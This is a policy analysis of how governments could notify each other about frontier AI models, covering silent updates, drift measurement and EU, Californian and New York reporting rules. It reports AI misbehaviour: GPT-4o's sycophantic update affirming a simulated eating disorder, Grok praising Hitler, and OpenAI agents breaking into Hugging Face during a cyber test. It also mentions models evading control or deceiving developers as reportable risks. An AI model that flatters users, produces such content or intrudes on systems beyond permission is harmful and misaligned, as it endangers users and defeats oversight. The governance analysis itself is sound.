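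Delaying notice gives a company time to secure its lead, but the notice is useful to the recipient only if the delay is shorter than the period of internal use. If governments reported the start of staff use two months late, notice of Mythos Preview would have been due on April 24, more than two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. With a one-month delay, it would have been due on March 24, two weeks before the announcement. That delay might have reduced the worry about revealing a lead, but not the worry about theft.

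Delayed figures are even less useful, because use changes so fast. The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. If the company calculated both figures in the same way, a government that received the August figure two months late would have underestimated current use by a factor of about four.

Rounding works better for measurements that are already uncertain. METR's estimate could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8, so rounding it to "about twice as fast" in a notice would lose almost no information. Bands are riskier because a small change can move a figure near a boundary into a different band. If a notice reported Claude's share of research in bands of 25 percentage points, the August figure of 26% would have fallen just inside the second band. A company that preferred the first band could have reached it by rating a few tasks differently.

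A normalized figure might set a company's use in January at 100 and report later months relative to that. The recipient would learn how fast use was growing but not how large it was. If the company then published the actual figure for any month, anyone with the normalized figures could calculate the rest. Rounding cannot hide the existence of an unusually strong model, which is the fact most likely to attract thieves.

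Confidential reports have worked well between companies and outside assessors. METR gave four companies private reports on their own models, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but could not edit METR's conclusions. California and New York already require confidential quarterly reports on risks from internal use.

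Confidential reporting works because the recipient does not compete with the company. An American company that reports to its own government can still keep its secrets from China, which would be impossible if the report went to China's government. Sharing with allies is easier, though their companies compete too. For rival states, the company could give the details to its own government, which would pass on only a short statement. An outside assessor could confirm that the statement was honest, but a rival might not trust an assessor that the company had chosen.

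A notice that combined all three remedies would contain very little. Once a quarter, a government might state whether any company under its jurisdiction had approved a model for staff use that was clearly more capable than those on sale. It would not name the company or give a date. If Anthropic had informed the US government, it could have answered "yes" on March 31, 2026, five weeks after the company's staff began using Mythos Preview and one week before the announcement. Other governments would have learned little, since Fortune had already reported that Anthropic was testing a dangerous model. They would learn more if the answer stayed "yes" for a year and no launch followed, because that would mean a company was keeping its best model for itself.

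## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and other changes after release

Even a publicly available model can change without outsiders being told. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, without announcing the change or renaming the model. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes the update as one of a regular series. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers.

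The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

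OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI released the update because of the test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

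OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one person who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

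About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality. Because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, a change that the company had tried on a few users reached the rest in two days without anyone installing anything. Hosting the model also let OpenAI undo the change, which Moonshot could not do for people who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Advance notice to other states would probably have failed for the April 2025 GPT-4o update. OpenAI expected "a fairly subtle update", so it would have had no reason to report a major one to its own government. A rule based on the cumulative effect of small changes might have covered the update, but only if somebody had known which changes to count. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to list their known limitations.

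### Six parts that can change under the same name

A user of ChatGPT or Claude deals with more than a set of weights. A developer can change any of these parts and keep the model's name:

- the weights
- the instructions given to the model
- the safeguards
- the tools it can use, including internet access
- the computing time it may spend on each answer
- the routing, meaning which model or server receives a request

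OpenAI released new weights under the old name GPT-4o, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same over a longer period. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) tracked "deepseek-chat", the name developers use to connect their software to DeepSeek's model, and found that it referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. If China had notified other states only of new names, they would have received one notice, in May 2024.

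Changes to instructions caused repeated problems at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The company blamed unauthorized edits for biased political answers from its chatbot Grok in February and May 2025, The Decoder (2025) reported. After the May edit, which required a specific response on a political topic, Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. On July 7, a software update accidentally reactivated old instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The software writer Simon Willison (2025) relays a reader's objection to blaming the instructions alone. The reader doubted that rewording them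 could push other companies' models so far, which would mean that Grok's training was also at fault.

Safeguards can differ between sellers of the same model, and they can change over time. Microsoft's Azure service filters the content of GPT-5 models by default, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own service for developers lacks this filter. Anthropic loosened its biology filters for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

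Grok 4 shows how internet access can affect a model's answers. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI responded by giving the model new instructions. A model that searches the web may also answer differently from one day to the next because the web has changed, even if its developer has done nothing.

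On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium to shorten waits. It explained the change to users in a message inside the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that its tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence, but users found the product less capable, and the company reversed the change on April 7. On April 16, it also told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

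In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in its service, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of them in the worst hour, on August 31. The other two corrupted some answers and made the system choose poor ones too often. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, it also admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Detailed reports from users helped the company find the causes, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

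| Change | Part of the service | Time in effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weights | About 5 days |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Instructions | 16 hours |
| Misdirected Sonnet 4 requests, August 2025 | Routing | About 30 days |
| Lower effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | Computing time | 34 days |
| Word limits in Claude Code, April 2026 | Instructions | 4 days |

If governments had promised to report such changes within a week, their reports on three of these five could have arrived after the change had ended. Two of the five were accidents, so nobody could have given advance notice of them.

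User complaints helped expose most of these problems, but people complain when a product gets worse for them. Few would complain that a filter had started letting more through, so a change that worries another state could last much longer than the flattery did.

### Measuring drift from outside

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure changes in a chatbot. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The tasks included saying whether a number was prime and counting the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits.

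| Correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prime or not | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, prime or not | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Much of GPT-4's apparent decline in arithmetic between March and June seems to have come from the June version not following the researchers' instruction to reason step by step. Its average answer when asked whether a number was prime shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the researchers asked for only a yes or no, GPT-4's score fell much less, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June.

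The first version of the study had reported an even larger drop, from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Every number in that test was prime. A reply, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 numbers that were not prime and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always "not prime" in June, so it had been bad at the task both times. The reply also objected to the study's coding test, which marked the June version down for adding text around its programs and did not check whether the programs worked. It concluded that the model's behavior had changed, but that the study gave no evidence of a loss of capability.

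Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers to the test, which gave the figures in the table. Many of these were probably easy, such as even numbers, which may explain why the March version's 84% looks better than guessing. The critics had left out numbers with small factors. A rule that based notices on test scores could have required one in June 2023 largely because GPT-4 had stopped showing its work.

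Other measurements from the period showed smaller changes. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT daily and monthly on questions from 21 benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts it found were below 5%.

The 2023 study compared versions that OpenAI had labeled as different. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, instead looked for changes in models whose labels stayed the same. Once an hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 services, each offering one model through one provider, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first words of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they used a statistical test to identify shifts too large to be noise. In experiments on small models, this method could detect a single step of further training.

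Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them involving open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be the most stable because the published files do not change. They found one at xAI and none in the 19 OpenAI services they watched. They did not track Anthropic or Google. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details.

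More recent work suggests that behavior can also change in ways that matter for safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed, though the model's name had not changed. However, none of the drift studies the paper reviews gives the smallest change its method could reliably measure.

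A foreign government could easily afford to watch for changes this way, since hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But the method cannot distinguish a retrained model from the same model running on new chips, and fewer than a quarter of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case where an outsider sees only the model's answers. In either case, a government could learn that something had changed and ask about it, much as WHO asks countries about outbreaks it has heard of from other sources.

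### Which changes matter to another state

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure. A developer would have to evaluate a model again after a large shift in test scores, a marked change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability. It would have to update the model's documentation after a measurable drift in behavior. It would also have to log any change to components such as instructions, filters, tools or routing within a set time. Abraham and Bucknall designed these rules for companies and regulators. European, Californian and New York law have their own tests for a modified model.

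If states had to tell each other about every changed component, they would send far too many messages. Anthropic's word limit would have required two notices that no foreign ministry needed, one on April 16 and another on April 20.

Loosening a safeguard can give users new capabilities even when the model's weights and underlying abilities stay the same. If Anthropic had switched off Fable 5's cyber filters, millions of people would have immediately gained access to Mythos 5's hacking skills. A rule triggered only by better scores would not have covered this change.

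States should also sometimes notify each other when a developer gives a released model live internet access or new tools. A model that could only explain how to attack a network may be able to carry out the attack itself once it can run programs and reach the network. In September 2026 OpenAI considered even limited internet access serious enough to pause training of its most capable models. Most of these additions are harmless, such as letting a chatbot look up train times, so a notice rule might cover only tools that let a frontier model act on other people's systems without asking its user first.

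Higher test scores matter less often to other governments. A gain of a few points on a mathematics test doesn't concern them, and a developer with a much stronger model usually wants customers to know. Dangerous skills are the exception, because an update that the developer presents as minor could sharply increase a model's hacking ability.

It is harder to say when states should tell each other about changes to a chatbot's instructions. In July 2025 Grok insulted Turkey's president and the country's founder, Atatürk. Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation, and a court ordered restrictions on access to the chatbot's content, according to eWeek. A few sentences of instructions had caused a legal dispute abroad, but xAI had not meant to activate them, so only an incident notification could have helped. Advance notice of deliberate changes to political instructions would also be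 risky, because some governments would use it to demand different answers.

The GPT-4o update had no obvious military or cyber significance, but it affected people in many countries, some of whom relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. Health ministries in those countries might have wanted to hear about it, ideally from OpenAI and on the same weekend.

### Whether a notice could rest on developers' records

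In a 2023 interview, Willison complained that OpenAI's models changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months" (Willison 2023). Developers now keep better public records. Abraham and Bucknall examined the records of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

All nine companies give at least some versions a distinct name, often with a date. OpenAI, for example, offers a version called gpt-5-2025-08-07. A dated snapshot like this is supposed to stay fixed, whereas a general name like "gpt-5" may later refer to a newer version. Only two of the companies publish a central list that matches their general names to current snapshots.

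Eight of the nine companies keep public change logs, but these record launches and prices more reliably than changes in behavior. Two companies mark changes that affect safety. Developers also publish system cards for important new versions, and sometimes addenda to earlier cards. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, compares the model's safety results with those of Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI publishes system cards for "big new launches", so updates like the one in April 2025 did not get one.

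These records would support a notice about a new snapshot sold to software developers. The notice could give the snapshot's name, release date and matching system card, which the recipient could look up. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 would be hard to match to a snapshot, because it describes tests of "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" without naming the dated snapshots. Anthropic was the only company in the sample that named the exact version it had tested, and even its card included some results from other versions.

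The records are weakest for chatbots, which most people use. Seven of the companies run one, and none discloses which snapshot is answering at a given time. Published instructions are also sometimes incomplete. VentureBeat reported that after the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions. Willison found that this public record lacked the line about offending people that xAI blamed in July. He noted that xAI updated the record by hand and urged the company to automate the updates.

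A withdrawal can also have more than one date. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku on its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. A notice on April 20 that the model had been retired would have been wrong for some customers for 143 days.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company is serving the model it tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies makes this possible, but they point to a method that might help. Replicate, a service that runs other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a different code. A developer could include a similar code in a notice without revealing the weights, and an inspector with access could check it later. The code would also have to cover the instructions and filters, or a company could change those without changing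 the code.

Companies' terms of use are another obstacle to checking a notice. Six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so a foreign government's testers might breach them by testing a model. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing, including audits, but a national law of that kind might not protect a rival state's intelligence service.

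Governments can therefore reasonably base notices about new snapshots on public records, but not notices about the changes to safeguards and tools that other states have most reason to hear about. For those, a government would need companies to keep a private log of each change, its date and its test results, and would pass on only the few entries that matter abroad. Some of this work is already under way, as Anthropic has committed since the trouble with Claude Code to running a broad set of tests on every change to that product's instructions.

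## When European, Californian and New York law requires a new report

A government can tell other states about a company's model only if it knows about the model. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report to public authorities. Each law has to specify when a changed model needs a new report, and states would face the same problem in defining a major change.

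The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

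New York is still setting up the office that will run its law. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September. Registration for developers opened on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office may have few staff to read the confidential risk reports that companies will soon send it.

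The rules may change again soon. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require independent audits and let regulators examine more closely how companies develop models. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have the same core priorities, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

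### The European two-week notice

The AI Act's strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Both thresholds allow exceptions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only turn speech into text is not general-purpose, because it does just one thing. The Commission admits that the amount of computation used in training is an imperfect proxy for capability, but developers can estimate it fairly easily.

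A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that its model will cross it. Companies set aside computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run begins. If a company decides in January on a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to launch the model in the fall, its notice is due in January. The deadline depends on what the responsible people know, as it does under the International Health Regulations.

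The company submits a short notice that gives the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. It may also argue that its model is, exceptionally, not among the most capable and should be exempt from the stricter duties. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risk.

This is the earliest notice that any of the three laws requires, and it does not depend on how the model is used or when the company launches it. Passing the notice to another state would reveal a training plan.

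### When a retrained model counts as new

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. This includes later training, compressing the model and merging its weights with others. The Commission explains in its guidelines that developers work in so many overlapping steps that it would be hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

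Under this definition, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are one model, so a notice rule between states that used the same definition would not have covered K3.1 Pro. The definition works better within the AI Act because the Act also requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date and continue assessing risks for as long as the model exists.

A company that retrains another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly affect what the model can do, how general it is or the systemic risk it poses. The Commission's rough test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the other company would cross that threshold by using more than 2 × 10²⁵ to change it. The new provider's duties then cover only its own changes. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation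 for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that this test never applies to the original developer, however much it retrains.

If a company retrains someone else's model and doesn't know how much computing power the original took, the guidelines provide fixed thresholds, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third mark, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

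A notice rule for open weights could use the one-third test to decide when a company that alters someone else's model becomes a developer itself. The test would exempt students and small firms. But it would also exempt retraining that removes a model's safeguards, because that takes little compute.

### What forces an update under the Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves many details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for models with systemic risk.

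A signatory first writes a framework, its general plan for managing these risks. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launching the model in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days, so it should have the plan at least a week before launch.

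Before the launch, the company also carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report.

After that, the company must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. In its account of the Code, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) mentions two examples: giving the model more tools and letting it use more computing power to answer. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the assessment must come before a significant update. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

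Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their frameworks. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing these on time, training compute, stages of development, who has access, computing power in use, or what the model can act on. The list is useful for drafting a notice between states because it covers wider access and new tools as well as more training. However, two companies can pick different trigger points and both comply.

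The Code has looser requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one already assessed. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reports that companies need not publish summaries of their reports on such models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that they can also skip the usual independent external evaluation, and that the comparison rests partly on whether the models have similar benchmark results.

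States could use the same idea to avoid sending notices about minor models. But the developer makes the comparison, and a foreign government that received no notice could not tell whether the developer had judged its new model similar or had failed to report it. Benchmarks could also miss an important difference, as OpenAI's tests did with the GPT-4o update.

### "Deploy" and "substantially modified" in California and New York

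The Californian and New York laws use nearly the same words. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to the strict European duties but to neither American law.

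The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵, the model becomes a frontier model. A company can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into many small updates.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. If Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the threshold, Anthropic deployed it on April 7, 2026, when its security partners began using it. Earlier testing by government organizations and use by Anthropic's own staff were not deployment. States could adopt this wording almost unchanged to define the first outside access.

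A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. A system card with this information is enough.

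Neither law defines "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a framework that includes its own method for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One advantage is that foreign governments can read the method and see whether a company follows it.

The RAISE Act also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the act's text, makes it a violation for a company not to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that promised a new report after any gain of five points on a hacking test could easily break its promise, and would be much easier to catch than one that promised a report after "significant" gains.

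### "Use it extensively internally"

Both laws also cover models that only the developer's staff use. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which is as vague as "large" internal use.

New York could fill this gap without a new law, because its office may write rules to implement the act. California has a narrower procedure. From January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "extensively" or "substantially modified". The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which would also matter to a foreign government.

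California and New York also require large developers to send confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the state's own office has to agree to it.

The summaries cover only catastrophic risks, which both laws define as risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A company could therefore send an accurate summary without mentioning that its unreleased model had doubled the speed of its research.

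### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper examined how the three laws and a proposed federal one handle internal use. They found three weaknesses, which affect each law differently.

| Gap | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Probably reaches internal use, but no court has ruled | Reaches it, but "extensively" has no definition | As in California, and only for models with a link to New York |
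| Fixed tests for changing systems | An update after a material change, as judged by the company | Quarterly summaries; the company decides what is substantial | As in California |
| Regulators' lack of information | Detailed reports only for models on the market | Summaries without the underlying data; no register | Summaries without the underlying data; a register of developers |

The gap over changing systems arises because a company can alter an internal model without having to consider customers. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company considered each change too small to matter, it never had to file an update. Events trigger updates under the European rule, and the American rules also set regular dates for them, but in both cases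 the company judges which changes are material. A notice between states would also depend on the company's judgment unless the trigger counted small changes together, as the American laws do with computing power.

Regulators also have few ways to learn what a company has not told them about its internal systems. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a model's code and weights, but they would first need to know the model existed. New York's register lists companies and people to call, but not the models those companies run internally.

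Insiders and incident reports may reveal some of what is missing. California protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report concerns, but New York's RAISE Act does not. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger.

But both laws define these incidents narrowly. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their cyber skills. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage. Under either law's definitions, a similar break-in would probably require a report only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls in a way that showed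 a greater risk of catastrophe.

Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without choosing one. A law could apply to any system that does important work for the company, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with weaker safeguards. This would target the risk well, but regulators could not easily check which systems qualify. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be harder to evade, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. States that distrust each other would probably prefer the computing threshold, since inspectors could at least check a figure in a company's records.

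### Does European law reach purely internal use?

Unlike the two American laws, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls its application an open question and finds four ways to argue that the Act applies. Any of these might be enough:

- the company puts a system into service in the EU for its own use
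- it makes a system available on the EU market for business use, including in its own business
- staff in the EU use the system
- someone in the EU uses what the system produces, even if it runs elsewhere

One argument against this relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a model together with the software around it. The Act covers systems a company puts "into service", but mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them "on the market". Apollo Research replies that staff rarely use a model without such software. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as being on the market once a company has built it into a system with tools and permissions.

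Other objections rely on the Act's exemptions for research. One covers research and testing before a model goes into use, so it would no longer help a company whose staff were doing real work with the model. Another covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research argues that this exemption is narrow and does not cover work on a company's next product. It points to EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions at laboratory scale. But the Commission could read the exemption more broadly, and a company might describe much of its AI research as science.

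Kwon and Casper also conclude that most internal systems fall under the Act. But they rely on the work of Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote Apollo Research's earlier report on internal deployment, so their conclusion adds little independent support. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Where a model is used could matter as much as the exemptions. If an American company ran a model only in San Francisco, for its staff there, and nobody in the EU used the results, none of the four arguments would clearly apply.

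Apollo Research argues that the Act does not apply to training before deployment, yet the Commission expects companies to send the two-week notice before they begin the main training run. These positions are consistent if the company intends to launch the model in Europe. But a company that intended to use its model only internally could argue that it owed no notice, and other states would have few other ways to learn of the model.

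Even if the Act covers internal use, the AI Office would learn little from the required documents. According to Kwon and Casper, it would receive mainly reports of serious incidents and the company's framework, which describes general procedures. The detailed Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market.

### One retrained model under three laws

Suppose an American company with more than $500 million in revenue has signed the European Code and sells a model it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In early 2027 it retrains the model, which can then work on a task for two days instead of two hours. The company's staff rely on the new version from March 1, and on May 1 the company launches it in Europe and the United States under the old name.

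| Date in 2027 | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| March 1: staff start using the new version | An updated Model Report is arguably due | No report |
| March 31: the quarter ends | No regular report on internal use | Confidential summary of catastrophic risks |
| May 1: public launch | The updated Model Report must be ready | Public report, if the company considers the change substantial |

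The company sent the Commission its two-week notice before the original training. It owes no second notice in 2027, because the retrained version is the same model. By May 1, however, it must reassess the risks and update its Model Report, because the model's ability to work alone for two days is plainly a material change.

It is less clear whether the update is due in March. A regulator could argue that the model has been on the market since its first launch and that the company now knows its old report is out of date. The company could reply that customers still have the old version, so its case for that version's safety has not changed. Because the European definition of a model is broad, officials may have a stronger claim to early information about a retrained model than about a new one that only staff use.

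In California and New York, the company should review its safeguards before it uses the new version extensively, but it doesn't have to tell anyone about the review. The summary at the end of March would cover the first month of use. If the company's quarters ended in February and May, its first summary covering the new version would be due four weeks after the launch. The company also doesn't have to name the model or mention the two-day tasks in the summary.

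On May 1 the company must apply its own definition of "substantially modified". If the definition refers to capabilities, the company must publish a new report. If it refers mainly to new model names, the company could launch without one, though officials might object that such a definition defeats the law's purpose. The New York registration would not help, because the company has to update it only when facts such as its owners or contacts change.

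Another state that relied on public documents would therefore learn of the new version on May 1 at the earliest, two months after the company started using it. If the company decided that nothing substantial had changed, the new version would not appear in those documents at all.

### What a government could pass on

The documents that governments receive would be of very different use to another state.

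| Document | What another state could learn | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| European two-week notice | That a company is training a very large model | Possibly before training |
| European framework | When the company expects to reach a higher level of risk | At least a week before launch |
| European Model Report | What the model can do and how the company limits the risks | By launch |
| American quarterly summary | Whether the company sees catastrophic risks in internal use | Up to three months late |
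| American transparency report | The release date, uses and main risks | By launch |

For some risks, the European frameworks require companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. Companies may give a range of dates. Even a rounded version of these forecasts would give a foreign government months to prepare, which no other document in the table offers so directly. The forecasts would also be among the most valuable documents for a competitor to steal.

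Such dates may turn out to be wrong. Samwald and colleagues expect the AI Office to treat what companies tell it about their plans as subject to change. A government that passed a date on to another state would need to warn that it might change, or the other state might mistake an ordinary delay for deception.

Confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can share. The Code places companies' submissions under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and security interests. The article allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that adequately protects it. Such an agreement would be realistic with a close partner but much harder to reach with a rival. The governments of EU countries may not have these submissions, because the Commission alone enforces these duties.

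California is stricter about the summaries on internal use. Only officials with a specific need to know may see them, and they are exempt from public-records requests. The clause that lets officials send incident reports and employees' complaints to the federal government does not mention the summaries. New York lets its office send both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities", but does not specify whether these could be foreign. Narayan proposes that American states share such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

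A message to another country would normally come from the federal government, which has a clearer legal way to get New York's summaries than California's. The two laws cover almost the same companies, so the New York copies might be enough. But federal officials would still have only the companies' own descriptions, with no test results to support them. They might have little to check those descriptions against apart from the voluntary federal framework, whose text is secret.

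A company can also report to a foreign authority directly. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and companies from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. OpenAI, an American company, made a disclosure to the AI Office in 2026. A single disclosure is weak evidence of how other companies would behave, and European officials have more influence over companies that want to sell in Europe. For models sold there, though, the Commission may learn of a major change from the developer without waiting for the US government. China's government has no such arrangement with American companies that do not sell their models in China, so it would depend much more on notice from the US government.

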